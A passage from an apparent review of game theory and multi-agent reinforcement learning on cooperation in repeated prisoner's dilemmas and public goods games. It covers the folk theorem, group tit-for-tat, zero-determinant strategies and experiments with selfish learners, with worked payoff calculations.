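Milder reactions can also make cooperation the best reply, at least between two players. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin, 2013) identifies a class of "good" strategies, which includes tit-for-tat. Against a good strategy, an opponent cannot average more than the payoff for mutual cooperation, and can average that much only if both players do. An entirely selfish opponent that cares about its long-run average then has no reason to do anything but cooperate.

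### Many equilibria

Players who retaliate can sustain many other outcomes as well, and the folk theorem describes the whole range. In the version for infinitely repeated games in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986), a set of average payoffs can arise in a Nash equilibrium if the game can produce them, each player gets more than its minimax payoff, and the players discount the future little enough. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it plays its best response. In the N-player dilemma this is 1, because the worst the others can do is defect, and the player's best response is then to defect too.

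The proof uses the same device as the patience calculation. Everyone follows an agreed pattern until somebody departs from it, and the others then hold that player to its minimax payoff forever. Carrying out this threat may hurt the punishers, in which case nobody should believe it. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore prove a stronger version in which punishing is always in the punishers' interest. With three or more players, this version requires a condition that allows the group to reward those who punish. The N-player dilemma doesn't need this condition, because universal defection is an equilibrium of the single round, so no player gains by cooperating once everyone else defects. Fudenberg and Maskin credit this simpler argument to Friedman.

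The theorem establishes which outcomes patient players could sustain, but not which one they will reach. In the group of five with γ = 0.8, the first three rows of the table are all equilibria, with totals of 15, 14 and 12.5, and so is universal defection, with a total of 5. In the equilibrium with a total of 14, one player defects forever and earns 5 per round while the other four earn 2.25 each, and none of the four can gain by defecting. Patterns in which players take turns add many more equilibria.

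At an equilibrium, no player wants to be the only one to change strategy, but the theorem does not show how players who start elsewhere would get there. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) starts from this limitation. It also notes that the set of equilibria grows as the game gets longer, so a longer game makes good outcomes possible without ruling out bad ones. But if the prisoner's dilemma has a fixed last round known to all players, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round.

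### Why reciprocity weakens in larger groups

Group size does not appear in the patience threshold because, in that calculation, all the other players permanently stop cooperating after a single defection. Less drastic responses to defection work less well as the group grows.

Suppose that everyone except the learner plays the probabilistic group version of tit-for-tat and that all are cooperating. If the learner defects once and then cooperates forever, it gains 2 immediately. In the next round, each of the others is less likely to cooperate by 1/(N − 1), and in every later round this shortfall shrinks by a factor of (N − 2)/(N − 1). Over all later rounds, the learner loses 3 points in total, whatever the size of the group. With two players, it loses all 3 in the very next round. With 25 players, the loss is spread over dozens of rounds, and a learner that discounts the future hardly notices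 it. The single defection pays unless

γ ≥ 2(N − 1)/(2N − 1)

which is 0.67 for two players, 0.89 for five and 0.98 for 25.

Cooperating earns the learner much less when the group includes defectors. Suppose that 12 of the learner's 24 partners always defect and the other 12 use group tit-for-tat. Even if the learner cooperates in every round, each of the 12 tit-for-tat players sees mostly defection and in the long run cooperates in only one round in 13. The learner then earns about 0.12 per round, compared with 1 if it always defected. In pairwise play with the same 24 partners, it could cooperate with the 12 who reciprocate and defect against the rest, for an average of 2.

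Boyd and Richerson reached a similar conclusion in 1988 about which strategies spread through a population. They matched defectors against versions of tit-for-tat that cooperate only if a minimum number of the other players did so, and found that large groups were more likely to end up in selfish states, according to Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*. A good minimum is hard to choose because a low one lets a defector benefit without losing anyone's cooperation, while a high one lets a single defector end everyone's cooperation. Suppose that half of a population cooperates only if everyone else does, and that groups form at random. In groups of two, such a player's partner is of the same type half the time, but in groups of 25, all of its partners are of the same type only about once in 17 million groups.

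This conclusion depends partly on the responses being all-or-nothing. Takezawa argues in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'* that the result changes significantly if players continuously adjust their contributions to the average of the others' contributions. Gradual responses may well help reciprocity spread, but larger groups still need more patience, as the calculation for group tit-for-tat showed.

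Hilbe and colleagues also simulated a process closer to learning, in which one player kept a fixed strategy in a repeated public goods game while the others experimented with alternatives and tended to keep those that gave them higher payoffs. In small groups, the fixed player influenced the others, who tended to become cooperative if it cooperated conditionally. In groups of eight, the others ended up with much the same strategies whatever the fixed player did, unless it always cooperated. In groups of any size, the others responded to a player that always cooperated by defecting.

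Part of this effect comes from the game's payoffs. The multiplier stayed at 2 as the group grew, so a player who contributed 1 got back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.25 in a group of eight, and therefore lost more by cooperating. Hilbe and colleagues cite other work in which one cooperative strategy remains successful in large groups if the return per contribution stays the same. The players in their simulation also had only five strategies to choose from.

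### Staying above the group average

Although one player may have little influence on how a large group behaves, it can control how its own payoff compares with the others' average. Press and Dyson discovered this for the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, extended it to groups of any size. A player with a zero-determinant strategy looks only at the last round and chooses its probabilities of cooperating so that, in the long run,

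others' average payoff = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l

whatever the others do. The player picks the slope s and the baseline l, within limits that depend on the game. (The name comes from a determinant in the original proof that equals zero.)

With s = 1, the player always earns the average of the others' payoffs. Group tit-for-tat does this in the public goods game. Over time, its user contributes exactly as often as the others do on average, and everybody gets the same share of the pot, so the user's payoff matches their average.

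An extortionate strategy sets l to the payoff from mutual defection and s somewhere between 0 and 1. Take the public goods game with four players, a cost of 1 and a multiplier of 2, where mutual defection pays 0, and let s be 0.8. One strategy that follows from Hilbe and colleagues' formula contributes with these probabilities:

| Others who contributed last round | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
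| If the player itself contributed | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| If it did not | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 |

The extortioner plays much like group tit-for-tat, but contributes a little less often when others are contributing. If the other three always contribute, the extortioner contributes in seven rounds out of nine. It earns 1.11 per round and each of the others earns 0.89, which is 80% as much. If the extortioner always contributed too, all four would earn 1. This exploitation is mild, and the group's total falls only from 4 to 3.78.

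The others can raise their average payoff only by raising the extortioner's too, so as a group they do best by always contributing. Each of them is still tempted to free-ride, however. If one stops contributing while the other two continue, the free rider earns 1.26, the extortioner 0.74, and the two remaining contributors 0.26 each. The extortioner still earns more than the others' average of 0.59, but much less than the free rider and less than it would if everyone contributed. Staying above the average is therefore a different goal from maximizing one's own payoff. If nobody else contributes, the extortioner soon stops too, and everyone earns 0.

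In larger groups, a single player can extort only a limited amount. In a public goods game with n players and multiplier r, an extortionate player can earn at most (n − 1)r/((n − 1)r − n) times the others' average payoff. With r = 2, that is 3 times in a group of four and 2.25 times in a group of ten. A player who simply defects achieves the same ratio. In the group of four, a defector earns 1.5 against three contributors, who earn 0.5 each. To exceed this limit, several players have to form an alliance and adopt an extortionate strategy together. The limit disappears once the alliance includes a share (r − 1)/r of the group, or half when r = 2.

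Another kind of zero-determinant strategy fixes the others' average payoff at a chosen level, regardless of what they do. With r = 2, a single player can do this only in groups of up to four. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* (Pan, Hao and colleagues, 2015) likewise finds that this is possible only in small groups or with a small multiplier. Most of this theory concerns average payoffs over an endless game, but *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (Govaert, 2019) extends it to players who discount the future.

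### Thousands of selfish learners

Wolfe and Plotkin ask where selfish learners end up when they all adjust at once. In their model, each of 2,500 agents plays a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma with every other agent. A player who cooperates loses c and gives its partner b. In the main simulations, b = 1 and c = 0.5, so each player gets 0.5 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

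Each agent has a reactive strategy, which consists of two probabilities. Reciprocity, p, is the chance that it cooperates after its partner cooperated, and forgiveness, q, is the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, constant defection has 0 for both, and generous tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q between 0 and 1. The model keeps both probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, so even an agent with the lowest values occasionally cooperates.

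The gap p − q measures how strongly a player responds to its partner. If an agent raises its long-run rate of cooperation by one percentage point, its partner's rate changes by the partner's p − q points. Each extra act of cooperation therefore lowers the agent's payoff by c and, through the partner's response, raises it by b × (p − q) on average. Cooperating more increases the agent's payoff if the partner's gap is greater than c/b, which is 0.5 here, and reduces it if the gap is smaller. Against a partner with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, cooperating ten percentage points more often adds 0.07 to the agent's payoff and subtracts 0.05. Against one with p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, it adds only 0.02 and still subtracts 0.05.

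At every step, each agent computes the small change to p and q that would most increase its average payoff against the whole population, and moves in that direction by an amount set by its learning rate. The update ignores the other agents' payoffs and does not anticipate how those agents will change, unlike some learning rules that try to shape a partner's next update. In one version every agent has a learning rate of 0.2, and in the other the rates vary between 0.01 and 0.39, with an average of 0.2.

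The agents start with random strategies, so the average gap is zero and every agent gains by cooperating less. Both p and q begin to fall. Forgiveness (q) soon falls to its minimum throughout the population, but the change in reciprocity (p) depends on the learning rates. Fast learners become defectors before slow learners have changed much, so the slow learners then face a population that mostly defects. A player surrounded by defectors rarely responds to cooperation, so its p barely affects its payoff. Against a population of only defectors, the gradient lowers q 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners that began with high reciprocity therefore lose their forgiveness but keep their reciprocity, and end up close to tit-for-tat. When all agents learn at the same rate, less of the initial high reciprocity survives.

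At this point q is at its minimum for everyone, and the spread of p decides the outcome. Partners with a gap above c/b push an agent towards more reciprocity, and partners with a smaller gap push it towards less. If all agents learn at the same rate, the partners with smaller gaps prevail and the whole population ends in constant defection. The reciprocators prevail when learning rates vary. Other agents become more reciprocal in response, cooperating then raises the payoff of still more agents, and forgiveness recovers. The population approaches generous tit-for-tat, with p close to 1 and q close to 0.5.

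Forgiveness stops increasing there because the gap is then exactly c/b, so no agent can change its payoff by changing its strategy. If the population becomes more forgiving than this, some agents start to defect more, and the others respond by forgiving less. The payoff at generous tit-for-tat is 0.499 per round, against 0.4995 if everybody always cooperated. In the defecting population it is 0.0005, so agents that tried only to raise their own payoffs have all lost nearly everything they could have earned.

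To check that the spread of reciprocity was responsible, Wolfe and Plotkin switched the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. The population that had learned at varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after all its agents switched to the same, sufficiently low rate. The population that had learned at equal rates still ended in defection after its agents switched to varied rates. Varied learning therefore matters early on, when it keeps some reciprocators in the population. Wolfe and Plotkin also knocked part of the population away from generous tit-for-tat in 500 simulations with varied rates and 500 with equal rates. The populations with varied rates always recovered high reciprocity, and the others never did.

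Wolfe and Plotkin's mathematical proof covers the path to defection more fully than the path to cooperation. They prove a condition that guarantees constant defection, and the equal-rate population met it by step 1,900. Their matching condition for the rise of reciprocity applies only if forgiveness stays at its minimum, and in the cooperative population forgiveness rose above that minimum before the condition was met. The evidence for the path to generous tit-for-tat therefore comes from simulations. Varied rates do not guarantee cooperation. For some ratios of benefit to cost, no amount of variation was enough, and outcomes were mixed in populations of ten.

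*Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) had already shown that a population of selfish learners can learn to cooperate where a fixed pair fails, even when all of them learn at the same rate. It used 1,000 learners and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two learners met, played a repeated game of 10,000 rounds on average, and each made one small change to its strategy to improve its payoff against that partner. When learners kept the same partner, the average payoff ended only slightly above 1, the payoff for mutual defection. When they met a random partner each time, the average payoff fell at first, then rose to its maximum of 3 as every learner came to cooperate.

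The recovery worked much as it did in Wolfe and Plotkin's model. Most learners drifted towards defection, but a few remained close to tit-for-tat and made cooperation profitable for whoever met them. In a stable pair, a defector meets such a player only if its partner is one. In the game from the previous section, where taking turns to defect gives each player 4 and mutual cooperation only 3, learners in large mixed groups discovered how to alternate, while most stable pairs ended up defecting.

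It is not entirely clear why equal learning rates were enough in one model but not the other. Chance may be part of the reason, because learners that meet different partners change in different ways, which keeps their strategies varied. When Wolfe and Plotkin added a little random noise to each update, their equal-rate population also approached generous tit-for-tat, although an isolated pair still ended in defection. But payoffs also recovered when McAvoy and colleagues calculated the result for an infinite population in which every learner follows the average gradient. The starting strategies in their model may have helped. They mostly drew the initial probabilities from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so more learners began close to tit-for-tat than in Wolfe and Plotkin's population. Even so, their randomly paired learners also did well when the initial probabilities were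 spread evenly.

Both results require some reciprocity at the start. If every learner begins by always defecting, they will keep defecting however much they mix. High initial cooperation is not enough either. McAvoy and colleagues point out that two learners who begin by always cooperating will end in mutual defection, because each discovers that it can defect without consequences, whereas two who begin with tit-for-tat continue to cooperate. Meeting many partners is not always an advantage. In a coordination game where the players do best by choosing different actions, stable pairs quickly came close to the best average payoff, but the mixed population had difficulty reaching it.

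Both models consist of pairwise games in a population. Each of Wolfe and Plotkin's 2,500 agents plays a separate game with each of the 2,499 others and responds to that partner's last move, so retaliation falls only on the defector, which is impossible in group play.

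## Experiments with learners among known types of player

When the other players follow fixed rules, the behaviour that earns a learner the highest payoff can help or harm the group, and replacing one of those players can change which it does.

In this example, five players repeatedly decide whether to contribute to a project. Contributing costs 1. If at least three players contribute, each player receives 3, whether or not they contributed. Otherwise nobody receives anything. The table gives a learner's long-run payoff per round in four groups.

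| The other four players | Learner earns if it contributes | Learner earns if it free-rides | Total if it contributes | Total if it free-rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cooperators, 2 defectors | 2 | 0 | 12 | −2 |
| 2 cooperators, 1 defector, 1 greedy player | 2 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 cooperators, 1 defector | 2 | 3 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 cooperators, 2 greedy players in step | 2 | 1.5 | 12 | 4.5 |

With two cooperators and two defectors, the project succeeds only if the learner makes the third contribution. A learner that maximizes only its own payoff will contribute, which raises the group's total payoff from −2 to 12.

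In the second group, a greedy player replaces one of the defectors. The greedy player contributes whenever exactly two others contributed in the previous round, because one more contribution would then have been enough. If the learner stops contributing, the greedy player contributes instead. The learner's payoff then rises from 2 to 3 and the greedy player's falls from 3 to 2, so the total stays at 12.

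The handover lowers payoffs for one round because the greedy player reacts one round late. In the round when the learner first stops, only two players contribute, so the learner earns 0 instead of 2 and the group's total is −2 instead of 12. In every later round, the learner earns 1 more than it would by contributing. Stopping is therefore worthwhile for the learner if γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 2, which means a discount factor of at least 2/3. A less patient learner keeps contributing, so the group avoids the failed round.

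When the learner plays with three cooperators and a defector, its contribution would be the fourth and would benefit no one. Free-riding raises the learner's payoff by 1 without lowering anyone else's, so the total payoff rises from 11 to 12.

Two greedy players can fail to coordinate. If they and the learner all free-rode last round, each greedy player sees two contributors, so both contribute. Each then sees three others contributing, so both stop in the next round. If the learner keeps free-riding, the total payoff alternates between 11 and −2, and the learner's own payoff between 3 and 0. The learner does better by contributing every round, which lets both greedy players free-ride. But if one greedy player starts as a contributor and the other as a free-rider, they stay that way, and the learner can free-ride safely.

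In the N-player prisoner's dilemma, a greedy player is just another defector and the learner's defection always lowers the total payoff, so this variety does not arise.

### Greedy players in published simulations

There appear to be no published experiments that put a learner in one group with cooperators, defectors and greedy players and report collective welfare. Some simulations include players called greedy, but the word has a different meaning there. In *N-Person Prisoners' Dilemmas*, Szilagyi (2009) describes agents with different "personalities", including stubborn agents that never change their action, conformists that copy the majority, and greedy agents that copy whichever neighbour earned the most. If every agent can see the whole population, the highest earner is always a defector, so a population of greedy agents defects from the second round on. If they see only the agents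 next to them on a grid, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators can be the highest earner in sight, and cooperation can spread.

Szilagyi (2015), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Contribution Games*, ran this second version with 10,000 agents. A contributor earned 2x − 1 and a non-contributor 2x − 0.5, where x is the share of agents who contribute. Populations that started with 10% contributors ended with 96%, and those that started with 90% ended with 83%. Szilagyi reports only these shares, but the payoff formulas give an average of about 1.5x − 0.5 per agent, which is roughly 0.94 for the first populations and 0.75 for the second, out of a possible 1.

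So far, "greedy" has described players that choose the best reply to the others' last moves. Such players would never contribute in this game, because holding back always earns them 0.5 more, and a population of them would earn −0.5 each. The two kinds of greedy player therefore produce nearly opposite outcomes.

The result for imitators also depends on the shape of the payoffs. When Szilagyi made the first few contributions more valuable than later ones, the share of contributors in most populations fluctuated wildly around 40%, though populations that started with very few contributors still reached 96%. Szilagyi also tried simple reinforcement learners, which become more likely to repeat an action that was rewarded. In the original game, when each agent's payoff depended on the whole population, the share of these learners who contributed settled at about 18% unless about 70% contributed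 at the start. At 18%, the average payoff is about −0.23, much worse than the imitators' and only a little better than when everyone defects.

### Cooperators and tit-for-tat players

Tcaci and Huyck ran the simplest test of exploitation, with one Q-learner and two cooperators. By round 10,000 the learner had averaged 4.84 per round out of a possible 5. They report no group totals, but these follow from their payoff formulas. Cooperating in a round lowers the learner's payoff by 2, so an average of 4.84 means that it cooperated in about 8% of rounds, some of them early on and some through exploration. The two cooperators averaged 1.62 each, which brought the group's total to 8.08 per round. If the learner had always cooperated, each player would have earned 3, for a total of 9.

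The rules of play matter much more when there are tit-for-tat players. In pairwise play, two tit-for-tat players matched with a defector defect against it after the first round but keep cooperating with each other. The three players' total is then 5 per round, with each player's score divided by its number of partners to make it comparable with group play. In group play, the tit-for-tat players cannot defect against the defector alone, so they soon stop cooperating altogether and the total falls to 3.

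In their larger experiments, Tcaci and Huyck placed one Q-learner among 4, 6 or 24 tit-for-tat players for 5,000 rounds. The cooperation rates below cover the last 50 rounds, and the totals follow from the payoff formulas.

| Players | Type of play | Tit-for-tat players cooperate | Learner cooperates | Total per round | Total if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Pairwise | 99% | 93% | about 14.9 | 15 |
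| 5 | Group | 68% | 68% | 11.8 to 12.9 | 15 |
| 7 | Pairwise | 98% | 94% | about 20.8 | 21 |
| 7 | Group | 56% | 48% | 14.8 to 16.4 | 21 |
| 25 | Pairwise | 99% | 92% | about 74.6 | 75 |
| 25 | Group | 20% | 12% | 35 to 39 | 75 |

The totals for group play are ranges because they depend on how often players cooperate in the same rounds. The higher figure applies if players cooperate independently, and the lower one applies if their cooperation coincides as much as their cooperation rates allow. For 25 players, even the higher figure is only about half the total under full cooperation, while the total for pairwise play almost equals it.

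In group play, the tit-for-tat players' cooperation rates are never far from the learner's, because each of them follows the average of the other players. If the learner cooperates in a fixed share q of rounds, the tit-for-tat players' long-run rate x must satisfy x = [(N − 2)x + q]/(N − 1), and the only solution is x = q. So the learner effectively sets the rate for everybody, although in a large group the others take dozens of rounds to follow.

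The learner would therefore do best in the long run by always cooperating, which would earn it 3 per round. In the group of 25 it earned about 1.6, losing nearly half of what it could have had. The tit-for-tat players earned slightly less than the learner, so anyone who judged the learner by its rank in the group would miss this mutual loss.

The learner's behaviour may still have been optimal for its discount factor. As the previous section showed, a single defection in a group this size increases the learner's discounted return unless γ is at least 0.98. Tcaci and Huyck don't report the discount factor for these runs, though they say that values such as 0.99 often lead to cooperation in group play.

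Learners with longer memory also cooperated more in group play. In groups of three, two Q-learners that remembered two rounds played with a tit-for-tat player that occasionally moved at random. Over 500 rounds, averaged across 100 runs, the learners kept cooperating about 80% of the time in pairwise play but fell towards 20% in group play. The totals work out at about 8 out of 9 in pairwise play and between 4 and 5 in group play. When the learners remembered three rounds and had a large discount factor, they cooperated 72% of the time in group play, for a total between 7 and 8. This comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because the second experiment also ran for 5,000 rounds and used a tit-for-tat player that did not explore.

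High cooperation can result partly from a failure to learn. In another run, two Q-learners played pairwise with each other and with a player that moved at random, and the learners cooperated 64% of the time. If they had always cooperated with each other and never with the random player, the rate would have been 50%, so they must have cooperated in at least 28% of their rounds with the random player. That player cooperated about half the time whatever they did, so their best reply was always to defect against it. Each time a learner cooperated with it instead, the learner's payoff fell by about 1.5, but the group's total payoff rose.

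### Learners that raise cooperation

Learners can also make tit-for-tat players more cooperative. In *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mixed learners and tit-for-tat players on a grid of 10,000 players, each with four neighbours. Each player made the same move towards all four. The tit-for-tat players copied the last move of one neighbour picked at random. Two cooperators earned 1 each, two defectors earned 0, and a lone defector earned 1.1 while the cooperator lost 0.1. Any pair's payoffs add up to the number of cooperators in it, so in this game, unusually, the cooperation rate equals the average payoff per interaction.

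Populations of only Q-learners reached an average of 0.29, and populations of only tit-for-tat players stayed near their starting average of 0.5. When more than 80% of the players used tit-for-tat and the rest were Q-learners, almost everybody cooperated and the average came close to 1. A handful of learners was enough to produce this result, but it took longer with fewer learners.

The same kind of learner lowered cooperation in Tcaci and Huyck's group of 25. The immediate consequences of one defection help explain the difference. On the grid, a learner among four cooperating tit-for-tat players gains 0.4 by defecting. Each neighbour copies the learner with probability 1/4, so on average one of the four defects in the next round, which lowers the learner's payoff by 1.1. With γ = 0.9, as in these simulations, the discounted loss is 0.99, more than twice the gain. In the group of 25, the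 learner gains 2 by defecting and loses only 0.125 in the next round, with the rest of the loss spread in small amounts over later rounds.

Sheng and colleagues also had each player choose at random in each round between tit-for-tat and its own Q-table. Cooperation came close to 100% in the long run even when players used tit-for-tat only a quarter of the time, but it was less steady. The players' Q-tables drifted towards defection, tit-for-tat made defection unprofitable, and cooperation recovered until the next drift. Cooperation declined as the temptation to defect increased.

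### Teaching a selfish learner to cooperate

A learner has to look far enough ahead to notice retaliation, even when it has a single partner that retaliates at once. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Establishing Reputation Using Social Commitment in Repeated Games*, demonstrated this with a small maze in which two agents had to cross a wall with several gates. An agent defected by taking the shortest route, which closed that route to the other. Two cooperators earned 24 each and two defectors 15 each, while a lone defector earned 30 and the cooperator 8. They compared two learners that predicted their partner's behaviour from its past moves. One judged an action by its payoff in the current round, and the other by the average payoff over the current and next rounds.

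Against tit-for-tat, the first learner learned to defect and earned about 15 per round, while the second learned to cooperate and earned about 22.5, short of the full 24 only because it sometimes explored. If tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, defecting earns 30 now and at most 15 in the next round, an average of at most 22.5, whereas cooperating earns 24 now and at least 24 in the next round if the learner chooses well. Since tit-for-tat earns about the same as its partner in the long run, looking one round further ahead raised the pair's total from about 30 to about 45.

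Simulated worlds have no single action for cooperating, so an agent must recognise a defection before it can retaliate. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) introduces a version of tit-for-tat that does this and tests it in Coins, a game in which two players move around a small grid collecting coins of two colours, one for each player. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Agents trained on their own rewards learned to take every coin, while agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards learned to leave the other player's coins alone.

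The reciprocating player starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner departs from that policy, it simulates the rest of the game repeatedly, both with the partner's actual move and with the cooperative one, to estimate how much the partner gained. When these gains pass a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation. A simpler player that treated any unexpected move as defection and then retaliated forever earned only 2 per game when paired with a copy of itself, compared with 63 for the reciprocating player.

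Their tournament of already trained policies allows the swap comparison. The table shows average payoffs per game.

| Fixed partner | Player cooperates | Partner earns | Player defects | Partner earns | Change in total from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | 68 | 109 | −56 | −83 |
| Defector | −56 | 109 | 2 | 2 | −49 |
| Reciprocating player | 65 | 69 | 32 | −14 | −116 |

Defecting raises the defector's own payoff against the first two partners but lowers the total payoff in all three cases. Against the reciprocating player, it also lowers the defector's own payoff by 33. The group loses most in this case because retaliation adds to the harm, but a self-interested player has no reason to defect against this partner.

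Lerer and Peysakhovich then tested whether a learner would discover this on its own. They fixed one player's policy and trained a new, purely selfish agent against it from scratch. The agent learned to take every coin when paired with either a cooperator or a defector, but it learned much more slowly against the defector, because a skilled opponent took most of the coins before a beginner could reach them. It learned to cooperate with the reciprocating player, and both players got higher payoffs than under mutual defection. They could not repeat this in their other test game, a version of Pong, because training became unstable at the required settings. The result therefore covers only one two-player game, in which retaliation always fell on the player who had defected.

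Partners who respond to bad behaviour can limit exploitation without preventing it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) places a learner with two fixed players that track reputations under a rule called stern judging, in which a player keeps a good reputation by cooperating with those in good standing and defecting against those in bad standing. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the learner averaged 3.62 per round, more than the 3 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. It did this by periodically defecting against a partner in good standing and collecting the 5 before anyone learned of the defection. A partner whose opponent averages 3.62 can average at most 2.07, so the pair's total was at most 5.69, compared with 6 under full cooperation.

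### Players that pursue different goals

Researchers can also fix what each agent is rewarded for and let its behaviour develop. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, did this with populations of 16 learners and nine kinds of reward. One kind was selfish. The other eight came in four pairs:

| Prosocial type | Rewarded for | Antisocial counterpart |
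|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | A high sum of both players' payoffs | A low sum |
| Norm-following | Avoiding a penalty for defecting against someone who cooperated last time | Defecting against such a player |
| Equality-seeking | Equal payoffs | Unequal payoffs |
| Kind | Cooperating | Defecting |

Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. In every episode, each agent saw every other agent's last move, picked a partner and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent used one neural network to choose partners and another to choose moves. Tennant and colleagues ran each of the nine populations 20 times, with 30,000 episodes per run.

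Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 and mutual defection gave each 1, while a lone defector got 4 and the cooperator 0. A player therefore always gained 1 by defecting, and its partner always lost 3. The group's payoff depended only on the cooperation rate, because the 16 games in an episode produced a total of 32 + 64f when a share f of all moves were cooperative. Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority did best, reaching about 70% cooperation by the end, or a total of about 77 out of a possible 96. Those with a norm-following majority reached about 60%, or a total of about 70. Populations in which most agents tried to minimise the sum of payoffs did worst.

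Selfish agents mostly defected, even among utilitarians, where their cooperation fell to about 10% in the second half of training. The exception was the population with an equality-seeking majority, where the selfish agent cooperated nearly 40% of the time. The payoffs may explain this. Two players earn the same amount only if they make the same move, so an equality-seeking agent does best by matching its partner, which gives it a reason to behave rather like tit-for-tat. A utilitarian has no such reason, because cooperating raises the players' total payoff whatever its partner does.

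Over the whole run, selfish and antisocial agents generally earned more than prosocial ones in the same population. This does not show how much an agent gained by being selfish, which would require the swap comparison. A selfish agent can earn more than the prosocial agents in its population even when every agent, itself included, would earn more under other rules.

Norm-following agents earned the least, and when they were the majority, their choice of partners lowered their earnings further. They learned early on to cooperate almost always, but they were penalized only for defecting against a partner who had recently cooperated. They could most reliably avoid the penalty by choosing partners who had just defected, since an exploratory defection against them broke no rule. The norm-followers therefore sought out the most aggressive agents, who repeatedly defected against them. In each such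 game, the norm-follower earned 0 and the aggressor 4, whereas two norm-followers would have earned 3 each.

Partner choice usually discourages defection. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), defection may deter others from choosing the defector again, which gives even purely selfish learners a reason to cooperate. The norm-followers removed that incentive by rewarding defectors with more games.

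A learner can protect itself from exploitation by making its concern for others depend on how they treat it. The learner in *SA-IGA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) maximises a weighted average of its own payoff and the group's average payoff. The weight on the group rises when the learner earns more than the group average and falls when it earns less. Against a selfish defector, the weight shrinks until the learner defects too. In the two-player game with the usual payoffs, this raises the learner's payoff from 0 to 1 but lowers the pair's total from 5 to 2. Avoiding exploitation therefore lowers the group's payoff, unless the threat of defection persuades the other player to cooperate.

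### What fixed companions can and cannot show

The best reply to fixed players is usually known, so experiments with them can distinguish a selfish learner from one that is bad at the game. The learner that averaged 4.84 out of 5 with two cooperators had clearly found its best reply, while the learners that kept cooperating with a random player had not. If only the learner changes, any change in the other players' payoffs is also due to it. Changes in payoff are harder to attribute to one agent in Tennant and colleagues' populations, where all 16 agents adapt to each other.

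However, finding the best reply is a poor standard of success for the group. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that a designer who asks for equilibrium in a one-round prisoner's dilemma has chosen a total payoff of 2 over one of 6 without saying so. The same applies to a designer who tests a learner among cooperators and rewards it for high scores.

Much of the result also depends on the other players in the group, as the threshold game showed, and unconditional cooperators are an unusual choice. In a public goods experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues, cited in *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators*, about a third of the people were free riders and about half were conditional cooperators. If the conditional cooperators retaliate firmly enough, cooperating can raise a patient learner's payoff in such a group, whereas it never does among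 unconditional cooperators. A learner trained among unconditional cooperators would learn to defect, which would eventually lower its own payoff if it were moved to a group of tit-for-tat players.

Fixed cooperators also make exploitation look more durable than it would be among players who can change their strategy. Tcaci and Huyck's learner could keep earning almost 5 per round for 10,000 rounds because its two companions kept cooperating despite losing nearly half their income. If they had switched to defecting, the learner would have earned 1 per round.

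Fixed players also cannot learn to exploit the learner, as some human players did in Crandall and Goodrich's maze. By alternating between cooperation and defection against the learner that looked one round ahead, these players earned 24 and 30 in turn, an average of 27, while the learner received 24 and 8, an average of 16. The learner kept cooperating because 16 was still better than the 15 it could expect from mutual defection.

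## Experiments in which all the players learn

When every player learns, exploitation rarely lasts. A learner that profits from defecting lowers its partners' payoffs, the partners learn to defect too, and soon all earn less than they would by cooperating. Most experiments with independent learners end this way, but the outcome can change with how the players learn, what they observe and whom they play.

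### The usual outcome

In 1996, Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites had Q-learners play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The learners found the best reply to tit-for-tat but had more difficulty when they played each other. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the claim that traditional reinforcement learning consistently converges to selfish strategies in such games.

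Later results mostly agree. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, a population of Q-learners played the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, earning 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Although the learners valued the future highly (γ = 0.99), they quickly learned to defect and never learned to cooperate, so each earned about 1 per game. In *Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks*, Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2021) studied groups of independent learners in a public goods game with richer and poorer players. At every level of risk tested, the learners fell short of the equilibrium that gives the highest payoffs when players of equal wealth use the same strategy.

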